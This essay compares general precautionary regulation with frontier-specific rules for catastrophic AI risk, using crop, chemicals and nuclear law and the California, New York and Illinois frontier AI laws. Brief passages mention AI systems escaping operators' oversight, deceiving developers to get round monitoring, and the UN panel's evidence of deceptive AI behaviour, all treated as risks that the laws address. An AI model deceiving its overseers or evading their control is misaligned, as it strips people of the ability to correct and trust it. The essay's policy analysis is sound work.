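# General Precaution or Technology-Specific Rules for Governing Advanced AI

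## What the two approaches are and what catastrophic AI risk asks of them

Governments that want to prevent disasters from artificial intelligence (AI) must decide how much of it to regulate. A legislature could require the makers of every AI system, from spam filters to the newest chatbot, to show that it is safe before releasing it. Or it could regulate only the few largest models in the world. The first approach would delay a lot of software that could never hurt many people, while the second works only if the law's drafters have correctly guessed which systems are dangerous.

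Lawmakers have faced versions of this choice before, with genetically modified crops, industrial chemicals and nuclear reactors. Those cases are evidence about how rules work once companies, regulators and voters respond to them, though they don't prove that AI resembles these technologies.

A *general precautionary regime* covers a broad class of products or activities and restricts them before anyone has proved harm. A *technology-specific rule*, or targeted rule, addresses one named technology, hazard or kind of developer and sets duties suited to it. In AI, the usual target is the *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Some people would instead regulate what users do with AI, mostly through existing laws. Others would impose a *general duty*, a broad legal obligation to prevent harm without specifying how, and add specific rules under it.

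The breadth of the word "AI", which covers search engines, chatbots, pricing algorithms and robots, complicates all of this. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects as different as faked videos, biased decision systems and rogue AI, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Curl and Rozenshtein advise lawmakers to identify the precise harm and the actor best placed to prevent it before using a broad category. That is sound advice for harms somebody can already describe, but the case for precaution starts from the worry that nobody can yet describe the worst ones.

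### Weak and strong precaution

The *precautionary principle* is the idea that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation.

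This is the weak form of the principle, and it requires less than its reputation suggests. It rules out one excuse for doing nothing but leaves open what a government should do, so a research programme or a reporting duty might be enough. The threatened damage must be serious or irreversible, the measures must be cost-effective, and states act "according to their capabilities". The principle does not specify who must produce the evidence.

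The strong form of the precautionary principle settles who bears the *burden of proof*, meaning whether the developer must show that a thing is safe or the regulator must show that it is dangerous. In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters in Wisconsin. Their statement, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *SEHN Statements*, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity rather than on the public.

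This version drops Rio's requirements that the harm be serious and the measures cost-effective, and it extends the approach to "all human endeavors". The organisers' reason, given in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), was that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left injured people with the hard job of proving which product had hurt them.

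A targeted rule can also be precautionary in Rio's sense. For example, a law that requires developers of the largest models to test whether they can help with biological weapons addresses the risk before anyone has used a model in a biological attack. People who favour targeted rules can therefore accept the weak principle. They disagree with Wingspread about how much activity should have to wait, and often about who has to prove what.

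### Three choices under one label

"General or specific" sounds like a single dial, but drafters have three decisions to make, and they can make each one separately.

One is the *trigger*, the fact that brings a product, activity or company under a rule. A *process-based* trigger depends on how something is made, and a *product-based* trigger depends on its properties. The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), the core of EU crop law, has a process-based trigger. It defines an organism as genetically modified if its genetic material has been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally", whatever the resulting plant is like, but exempts some older techniques with long safety records. In June 2026 the EU decided to move partway towards a product-based trigger. Plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could have produced will count as conventional plants, as Europe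 Sun reported in *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. The European Commission notes that the old rules apply to these plants until 17 July 2028.

AI triggers divide along the same line. A *compute threshold* depends on how developers made the model, specifically the number of calculations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A *capability threshold* depends on what tests show the model can do, such as giving substantial help in making a biological weapon. Compute is a convenient trigger because developers know it before training starts, but it is only a proxy for danger. Chemicals law also uses a proxy. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, the duty to register a substance begins at one tonne a year, according to *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. Tonnage roughly indicates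 how much of a substance people might be exposed to, but not how poisonous it is.

Drafters must also decide who bears the burden of proof. Under Article 5 of REACH, headed *No data, no market*, a company may not make or sell a substance in the EU if it has not registered it where the law requires. Manufacturers and importers have to demonstrate how far people can use the substance safely, according to a European Parliament summary. US law long put the burden on the regulator instead. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must find that a chemical presents an "unreasonable risk" before it can restrict it. *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (Yen and Bowers, 2021) found that the agency has restricted few of the chemicals already on the market before 1976. But since Congress amended the act in 2016, the agency has had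 to reach a decision on each new chemical before manufacture begins, according to the EPA's *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act Implementation Activities*.

Approval rules differ slightly on what counts as safe enough. Under the EU crop directive, an authority should consent only once it is satisfied that the release "will be safe for human health and the environment". The US standard for nuclear power plants is slightly looser. Nobody may build and operate a plant without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose *Common standards* require the applicant's plans to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant will not endanger public health and safety. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the applicant supplies the information the NRC uses to judge this.

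The meaning of a legal phrase can change even when its wording doesn't. In 1991 a federal appeals court read "unreasonable risk" as requiring the EPA to weigh the costs of acting, and threw out parts of its asbestos rule. Yen and Bowers explain that the 2016 amendments stopped the agency from considering costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, but still require it to consider them when it chooses a restriction.

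The table places six laws on each choice, with the two AI laws as legislators first passed them in 2024 and 2025.

| Law | Trigger | Who must produce the evidence | What counts as safe enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU crop law | Genetic change of a kind that does not occur naturally | Developer, before any release | Authority satisfied that the release "will be safe" |
| EU chemicals law (REACH) | One tonne or more of a substance a year, with exemptions | Manufacturer or importer, before sale | Adequate control of the risks the company has identified |
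| US chemicals law (TSCA) | Industrial and commercial chemicals, with exclusions such as pesticides and drugs | Mainly the regulator, which can order companies to supply data | No "unreasonable risk" |
| US reactor licensing | Building or operating a nuclear power plant | Applicant, before construction and operation | "Reasonable assurance" of public safety |
| EU AI Act | Mainly listed high-risk uses, and general-purpose models presumed risky above 10²⁵ FLOP | Provider, usually by assessing its own product | For listed uses, an acceptable remaining risk; for the largest models, mitigation of "systemic" risks |
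| California's frontier law | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP, with the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million | Developer, which publishes its own safety framework and needs no approval | Thresholds that the developer sets for itself |

Among these laws, broader coverage does not consistently mean stricter requirements. Reactor licensing has about the narrowest trigger in the table but places one of the heaviest burdens on the developer. US chemicals law covers most of an industry, but for older substances the regulator must prove the danger. Under California's law, which is also narrow, a developer can release its model without prior approval if it publishes its framework and follows it.

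The law on genetically modified crops doesn't fit neatly into either approach. It covers a single technology, but it is general within that technology, requiring authorisation for both a potato that resists disease and a maize plant that makes its own insecticide. A frontier AI law could become similarly broad if its compute threshold stays fixed while ordinary models grow past it, since a rule for a handful of developers would then apply to hundreds.

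### How rules miss, and two kinds of reaction

*Overbreadth* means that a rule covers activity that poses little of the danger the rule was written for, as with the spam filter waiting for its safety certificate. *Under-inclusion* means that a rule misses activity that does pose the danger. For example, a small model trained on biological data might help a poisoner more than a giant chatbot does, yet fall below every compute threshold. A badly chosen trigger produces both faults at once, though drafters often speak as if they had to trade one against the other. The crop directive covers a gene-edited plant that a conventional breeder could have produced by crossing, but not a herbicide-tolerant plant that a breeder did produce that way, even if the two raise the same worries about weeds.

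Writers on regulation use "backlash" for two different things. Here, *backlash* means political reaction that weakens, delays or repeals a rule. It comes from companies that find the rule expensive, legislators who fear losing an industry to another country, or users who want the product. *Public rejection* means reaction against the technology itself, as when shoppers refuse modified food or a town votes against a reactor. Public rejection tends to make rules stricter, and an accident under a thin rule can provoke it. Overbreadth is a plausible cause of backlash, since each harmless product a rule covers gives another company a reason to lobby against the rule.

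### The catastrophes at issue

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Legislators have set much lower thresholds. California's law, for example, counts an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. A lower threshold requires a broader law, because AI could plausibly kill fifty people in many more ways than it could kill millions.

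Three dangers recur in company safety policies and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models: weapons misuse, cyberattack and loss of human control. The EU code adds a fourth, harmful manipulation. In weapons misuse, a model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Chin breaks the biological case into steps: a model with the relevant capability is the hazard, the release of an agent is the event, and mass injury and death are the consequence. A government can intervene at any point along that path, by restricting the model, checking who its customers are, or controlling laboratory supplies. Cyberattack follows a similar path, with power grids or hospitals as possible targets. Humans could lose control if an AI system suddenly escaped its operators' oversight, or if people gradually handed over decisions until they could no longer take them back.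 Both can happen without anyone intending harm, and a law that punishes malicious users would not deter anyone in those cases.

A UN scientific panel of 40 experts says in a preliminary report that AI systems already reason at expert level in mathematics and science, and that the complexity of the tasks they can do doubles every four to seven months (Business Standard, *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*, 2026). The panel expects more use of agents, which carry out real-world tasks on their own, and points to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI.

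Three features of this technology would make any rule hard to apply well. The first is that frontier models are general-purpose. As Chin observes, the biological knowledge that makes a model useful for medical research also makes it useful to an attacker. Regulators therefore cannot sort models into medical ones and dangerous ones as they might sort chemicals by use. They can write rules for the model, which burden every harmless use of it, or rules for particular uses, which require them to anticipate which uses will matter.

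AI also changes faster than legislators work. The European Commission proposed its new rules for gene-edited plants in July 2023, and they will apply from July 2028. If AI kept up the pace the UN panel describes, there would be between eight and fifteen doublings in five years. A capability that needs an enormous training run when a bill is drafted may need only a modest one by the time the law takes effect, and a fixed compute threshold would then miss it. General wording stays applicable for longer, but someone still has to decide what it means for a system that did not exist when legislators voted.

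Some harm cannot be undone. The EU crop directive gives this as a reason for caution, because living organisms reproduce and cross frontiers, so the effects of releasing them may be irreversible. An AI model spreads in much the same way once its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can copy the file and no one can recall every copy. For most products, regulators can wait for injuries and then tighten the rules, but waiting fails if the first injury is a catastrophe.

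Such an outcome is a *tail risk*, meaning it is unlikely but so harmful that it can dominate the decision. Suppose releasing a model carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing three million people. The expected toll would be 3,000 deaths, more than from an accident certain to kill a thousand. But nobody can measure that probability. The evidence may well allow for one a hundred times higher or lower, so the same calculation could support either banning the model or doing nothing.

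This is why the burden of proof matters so much in the AI debate. Business Standard reported that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel also found that evidence lags behind the technology and that safety tools often depend on limited test data from the companies. If a regulator had to be satisfied that a release will be safe, as under EU crop law, an honest developer of a frontier model might never get consent. Given the same facts about the model, a regulator that had to prove an unreasonable risk, as the EPA must for older chemicals, might never be able to act.

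## The case for a general precautionary regime

Supporters of a general precautionary regime think a developer should delay a frontier model until it can show that the model is safe. They see this delay as the purpose of the rule. Their reasons come from probability theory, decision theory, experience with laws that went out of date, and international law. A reader can accept some of these reasons and reject others, and some support broader rules than others.

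### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that even a tiny chance of ruin is unacceptable if people keep taking it, because enough repetitions make ruin almost certain. They use *ruin* to mean a loss that nobody can recover from, as when a gambler loses all his money and can't keep playing to win it back. For a society, it would mean something like the extinction of humanity.

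If the chance of ruin is *p* each year, the chance of ruin at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A yearly risk of 1% therefore becomes a risk of about 63% over a century. Taleb and colleagues use a smaller risk as their example, one in ten thousand. Taken once a year, it adds up to only about 1% over a century but about 63% over ten thousand years. Each exposure looks reasonable by itself, and someone who accepts one has no obvious reason to refuse the next.

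They also reject cost-benefit analysis for such cases. Because ruin is permanent, they treat its harm as infinite. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero outweighs every finite benefit. Scientific uncertainty then becomes a reason for more caution, since a wider range of possible outcomes includes more disastrous ones. People in AI policy often argue the opposite, that shaky forecasts of catastrophe are a reason to hold off regulating.

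Taleb and colleagues would make developers prove safety for only a few technologies, those whose harm can spread through a whole system and where one extreme event can outweigh everything else. They exempt nuclear power, at least in small amounts. A reactor accident can do great damage, but most of it stays local and researchers have studied the risk extensively, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis can deal with it. They would require proof for genetically modified crops, which breed with wild plants and can't be separated from them again. By 2014 modified varieties also made up almost 90% of corn and 94% of soybeans in the US, so a hidden defect could reach nearly everyone. Traditional breeding produces bad varieties too, but they tend to die out locally before they spread far.

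On this test, an AI model with published weights belongs in the same category as the crop, and a spam filter doesn't. The ruin argument therefore supports a very heavy burden of proof for some AI systems but gives no reason to delay all of them. It does favour general rules in one respect, because a regulator would need to show only that harm could spread, not what the harm would be.

The arithmetic depends on the annual risk staying constant. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total chance of disaster would never exceed about 2%, however long development continued. A government that expected safety research to make AI steadily less dangerous might sensibly slow development for a while without stopping it for good.

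A worse problem with the appeal to infinite harm is that it also applies to refusing to build advanced AI. There is presumably some chance that advanced AI would prevent a disaster that would otherwise end humanity, such as an engineered plague, so refusing to build it also carries an infinite expected harm. Comparing expected harms then gives no reason to prefer either choice. Taleb and colleagues limit their argument to "genuine" risks and treat some others as practically zero. But somebody has to decide which remote possibilities are genuine, and that requires the probability estimates the argument was meant to avoid.

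### Choosing without probabilities

Decision theorists have a different argument for cases of *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which people can describe the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats AI as a possible example. Some people believe it could cause human extinction but may have no sound basis for saying how likely that is.

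Regulators can sometimes decide without knowing probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, imagines a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulator should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This method fails when the ranges overlap, for example when a technology's harms could range from nothing to extinction and its benefits from nothing to trillions of dollars.

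The *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is meant for situations where the odds are unknown. Sunstein borrows an illustration from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or earn you a slap on the wrist. B is plainly better if you know nothing about the odds, but you might well take A if you knew it was 99.99999% likely to pay out.

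Maximin therefore needs conditions, and the political philosopher John Rawls gave three: the chooser cannot assign reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. A regulator using his version could ignore a purely fanciful AI threat, however terrible.

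In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues that when catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. His argument rests partly on Knightian uncertainty. It also rests on the fact that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and that politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. For irreversible harm, Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends paying for an "option" to prevent it later. An AI developer could do this by keeping a model's weights private while outsiders test the model, since the developer can always publish them later.

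AI fits Rawls's second condition badly, because someone who expects AI to cure cancers would not regard the gains given up by choosing the safest option as trivial. Sunstein himself warns that maximin is problematic when removing the worst case would impose high costs, eliminate large benefits or "miracles", or create new risks of unknown size. A regime covering all AI would be much more likely to do these things than a hold on a few extreme systems. Supporters can answer that a hold only postpones the benefits. That is a fair reply if the wait is short and has an end, but patients who die during it would still miss those benefits.

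### Whether precaution forbids everything

The best-known objection to strong precaution is also Sunstein's. He wrote in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all", because both regulating and not regulating create risks. If a risk of harm is enough to forbid a step, the principle forbids every available step, including doing nothing. A regulator who blocks an AI system that finds software flaws may protect hospitals from attackers who would misuse it, but may also leave flaws in those hospitals' software unrepaired.

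Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more strongly than forgone gains, so an injury from a new product matters more to them than an illness it would have prevented. They also tend to believe that nature is benign, and both tendencies make them warier of anything new.

Gardiner's conditions offer one answer to the objection that precaution forbids both acting and waiting. His principle applies only when a threat is catastrophic and credible and the forgone gains matter little, so most of the time it forbids neither. It doesn't help when both could credibly end in catastrophe, and some people in the AI debate think AI is such a case.

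In his 2015 book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel requires consistency, meaning that the standard of harm and evidence a regulator uses to justify a precaution must not also rule that precaution out. Suppose a regulator bans a model because it might conceivably help a poisoner. The ban might conceivably lead to deaths too, so bare possibility is too low a standard. The regulator has to demand better evidence, until the standard rules out the model but not the ban. Steel also asks regulators to prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

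Andy Stirling, who studies technology policy at the University of Sussex, argues in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016) that precaution was never one-sided, because it applies equally to every option, including doing nothing. He says its purpose is to steer innovation towards better alternatives. Energy policy shows how hard it can be to apply precaution to every option in practice. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* asks whether a cautious government, given what it now knows about climate change, would still avoid nuclear power or would build more of it.

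These replies make precaution coherent, but they give up much of the regime the Wingspread group wanted. A regulator who must compare the dangers of acting and waiting cannot make a whole class of products wait automatically. Stirling says that precaution need not mean banning anything. Since Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophe, the two sides are closer on extreme AI risks than their language suggests. They still disagree about how much ordinary activity to delay because of those risks.

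### Hazards nobody has listed

The drafters of a targeted rule can only address dangers they have thought of. In *Accountability of Generative AI*, Nakao (2025) similarly argues that rules that sort AI by use can miss the general risk of the technology, because evaluating one application at a time reveals only that application's risks. Even experts cannot fully trace why a generative model produces a particular output. If that proves impossible to fix, Nakao suggests treating such models like natural phenomena that people use without fully understanding them. Governments already do something similar with new medicines by requiring companies to test them before selling them.

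Nakao's short paper doesn't propose a trigger or a safety standard, and would leave the acceptable level of risk to public discussion. The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, because a drug trial tests a product for a stated purpose on a sample of patients, while a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test.

Laws also become outdated as technology changes. Legal scholars have long debated *technology neutrality*, the idea that a law should describe effects or functions and avoid naming particular technologies. The Australian scholar Lyria Bennett Moses has catalogued the legal problems that technological change creates. New conduct may need a rule that doesn't exist. It may be unclear how an existing rule applies, or the rule may cover too much or too little or no longer serve a purpose. A fixed compute threshold could easily run into several of these problems, whereas a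 requirement that "AI systems must not endanger the public" would last longer.

That durability makes the law less clear. Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch scholar of technology law, describes a trade-off between making a law last and letting people know what it requires. The British scholar Chris Reed has warned that neutral drafting can become too vague to guide anyone. An engineer can check whether a training run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP but cannot check in the same way whether a model endangers the public.

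Vague rules work well enough for most products because courts can settle their meaning after the first accidents. For catastrophic risks, the meaning has to be settled before any harm occurs, so a general precautionary rule would probably need a regulator with the power to approve or refuse releases and the staff and technical knowledge to use that power well.

### A duty under international law

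Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. The precautionary principle appears in treaties on climate change, the oceans and biodiversity, and EU courts have extended it to public health. From this, they conclude that it is now a general principle of international law and also covers dangerous technologies.

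The case for a general precautionary regime also draws on the human right to life. In guidance adopted in 2019, the UN Human Rights Committee said states must take due care against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life. The danger need not be imminent. In a case against Australia, the committee considered what rising seas might do 10 to 15 years later. The danger also need not be caused by humans, since the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a natural disaster. States may also be responsible when activities on their territory endanger people abroad, which would matter for the few countries that host the leading AI developers.

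According to Druzin and colleagues, a state meets this duty by continually assessing the risk and setting up a legal framework for licensing, security and supervision. They would go further and put the burden of proof on developers, who hold most of the information about their own systems. Governments would then not authorise an AI product until they fully understood its possible harms, including any threat to human existence. They recall small island states' fear in 1991 that waiting for conclusive evidence of climate change would kill them.

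Critics such as the legal scholar John McGinnis argue that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks speculative, so governments should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues answer that the Rio Declaration asks for "cost-effective" measures, which they read as the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection. On that reading, a government does not have to show that a precaution's benefits exceed its costs.

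The most ambitious parts of the proposal have the weakest legal basis. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that a reversed burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. In a 2010 ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse that burden. In a 2006 case about Europe's treatment of genetically modified crops, a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. Human rights law also binds only states, so it could apply to private developers only through national legislation.

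Even if a court accepted the whole duty, states would keep some freedom over how to fulfil it. A licensing law for five frontier developers might satisfy the court as well as a regime for all AI. The argument therefore supports regulating AI but gives only weak support for regulating it broadly.

Campaigners have asked for something similar without relying on the courts. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI, but no pause followed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and strong public support for building it.

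A ban on superintelligence would apply the Wingspread Statement's burden of proof to one future technology. Because the ban has to take effect before superintelligence exists, officials would also have to restrict the less capable systems that might lead to it. Drawing the line early enough to be safe would catch many systems that would never have become superintelligent, but if officials waited for clear signs, they might act too late.

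### How often precaution has been wrong

Governments that act before they have proof will sometimes regulate things that turn out to be harmless. Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often this has happened in their study *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume *Late lessons from early warnings*. They searched the literature, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation of health or environmental risks.

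Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a public authority had taken regulatory action and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected danger did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases qualified. In about a third, the danger was real, as with acid rain. In another third, where they placed mobile phones, the science was still unsettled. Most of the rest were scares that no regulator had acted on, such as a supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, or cases where critics had considered only one of several dangers.

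The four genuine false alarms were all American: a warning label on saccharin, long reluctance to allow food irradiation, extra corn planting against a blight that did not return, and the swine flu campaign of 1976. The last began when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinating the whole population, and about 40 million of 200 million people received the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and the campaign caused some deaths. But a precaution can be reasonable even if it proves unnecessary, and officials had serious reasons for acting. They believed that every previous new flu strain had led to a major epidemic, and the one in 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans.

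Hansen and Tickner's evidence doesn't support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. When the study first appeared in 2007, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that it labelled risks "real" on weak grounds, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. The study's definition of a false alarm also favours precaution because it excludes unsettled cases. If all of those cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to more than thirty.

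The 88 cases are a collection of complaints, not a sample of precautionary rules, so four out of 88 does not mean that precaution goes wrong 5% of the time. Nobody would have complained about a useful product that a company never tried to develop because approval looked too difficult. For AI, these unseen losses might be the largest. Still, the review weakens a standard argument against precaution, because many of the critics' favourite examples are poor ones.

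### Whether a general principle makes law more cautious

The European Union wrote the precautionary principle into its treaty in 1992, while the United States has never adopted it as a general basis for regulation. If general principles shape detailed law, European rules should have become noticeably stricter than American ones. The Regulatory Review gives the familiar account that American health, safety and environmental standards were usually stricter from 1960 to 1990 and that Europe took the lead afterwards. The political scientist David Vogel made the same argument in a book based on prominent cases.

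Prominent cases may be unusual, so for *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) selected 100 risks at random from a list of 2,878 they had compiled from published sources. For every year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers judged whether Europe or the United States had the stricter rules on each risk. They scored +1 for Europe, −1 for the United States, and 0 for a tie or too little information.

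Averaged over the whole period, the scores showed no significant difference. Europe became slightly more cautious after about 1990, but by 2004 its average lead was still less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. Behind that average lay a lot of variety:

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout (including 12 with no information on rules) | 33 |
| Europe always stricter | 11 |
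| United States always stricter | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back-and-forth or other complex pattern | 12 |

Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues later defended this approach against Vogel and others in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013). Only 5% of the sampled risks showed the full reversal Vogel described, in which Europe and the United States swapped places as the more cautious side. In their separate case studies, Europe became more cautious about modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, while the United States became more cautious about mad cow disease, fine particle pollution, tobacco smoke and terrorism. They attribute such differences mostly to particular crises and the public's response to them.

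The scoring has limits that matter for catastrophic risk. Hammitt and colleagues compared the rules governments enacted, not how well they enforced them. They also gave every risk equal weight, so a large difference over a few very serious dangers could be obscured by dozens of minor ones. The study also cannot show how strict Europe would have been without the principle.

Even so, Europe adopted the principle without paralysing its economy or regulating everything more strictly than America did. It also did not become reliably more alert to danger in general. A legislature that merely declared AI subject to the precautionary principle would probably change little. To delay risky systems, it would have to specify which ones must wait, who must produce the evidence, and who can refuse permission.

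## The case for rules written for frontier AI

People who prefer targeted rules say special duties should apply to the most capable AI systems, which only a handful of companies can afford to build. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten US firms make them. If the risk of catastrophe comes mainly from those systems, a law can put heavy duties on a few rich companies and leave the rest of AI alone.

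Such a law would also be easier to enforce. A regulator with fifty specialists could get to know ten companies well, but could barely keep up with the paperwork from ten thousand. And makers of harmless software would have no reason to lobby against it.

The case for frontier rules assumes that dangerous capabilities will remain expensive to develop. But California's legislators acknowledged in their own frontier law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

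### What three states require

California enacted the first of three state frontier AI laws in September 2025 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York has since replaced its original law with the version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which follows California's wording closely. Illinois added the third, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that the three laws appear intentionally coordinated.

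All three apply to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which adjust a model after its main training. Reaching 10²⁶ would take about 116 days on 10,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second. Most of the duties fall only on *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

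New York and Illinois also share California's definition of catastrophic risk, with its thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion of damage. The risk must be foreseeable and material, the harm must come from a single incident, and a fall in share prices does not count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
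- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition has gaps. If a criminal gang closely directed a model while it attacked a power grid, the attack would have human oversight and so might fall outside the definition, regardless of how many people died. The words "single incident" also seem to exclude a gradual loss of control.

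A large developer must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. It must also cover risks from models used only internally. With each new frontier model, the company publishes a summary of its risk assessments. It also sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of internal use, normally every three months. None of the three laws requires a developer to wait for approval before releasing a model.

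Developers must also report four kinds of *critical safety incident*. Three require actual harm: harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. So if a spy copied a frontier model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft. This is a serious omission, because a near miss may be the only useful warning before a disaster.

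| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
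| Registration of large developers | None | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Yearly independent audit | None | None | From January 2028 |

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could face it. Failure to register costs $1,000 a day in Illinois, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the same figure for New York. Only a state's attorney general can sue for the main fines.

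State officials will therefore depend heavily on what insiders tell them. California and Illinois bar developers from retaliating against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger. Illinois will also require the yearly audit, which is a first for a US state AI law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must have access to unredacted documents. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework, and so could approve a company that had followed a poor framework.

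### Two developers

A hypothetical company, Northgate, has revenue of $3 billion. It trains a chatbot with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses another 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, for a total of 2.4 × 10²⁶. Northgate is therefore a large frontier developer. It must publish a framework and a report on the chatbot, submit its internal assessments, report incidents, register in New York and Illinois, and eventually pay for an annual audit.

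Quill, another imaginary company, has thirty employees and revenue of $20 million. It downloads a free model that somebody else trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and uses 10²⁴ more to train it in virology. The total is 4.1 × 10²⁵, less than half the threshold, so Quill has no duties as a frontier developer in any of the three states. That is the right result for most companies of its size, but Quill has built the kind of small biological model that might be more dangerous than a much larger chatbot.

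Quill might fall outside California's and New York's laws even if it started with a free model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Both states define a frontier developer partly by the computing power it has itself used or intends to use, and Quill would have used only a tiny share of the total.

If Quill later trained a model above the threshold itself, it would have to publish a basic report on each release and report any incidents. But it would not need a framework until its revenue passed $500 million, and the main fines apply only to large developers. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell yet would be treated just as lightly.

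### Compute, capability or company

The compute threshold causes several of these gaps, but developers know before training whether they will cross it, and outsiders have some chance of checking. California's law requires officials to consider both points when they review its definitions.

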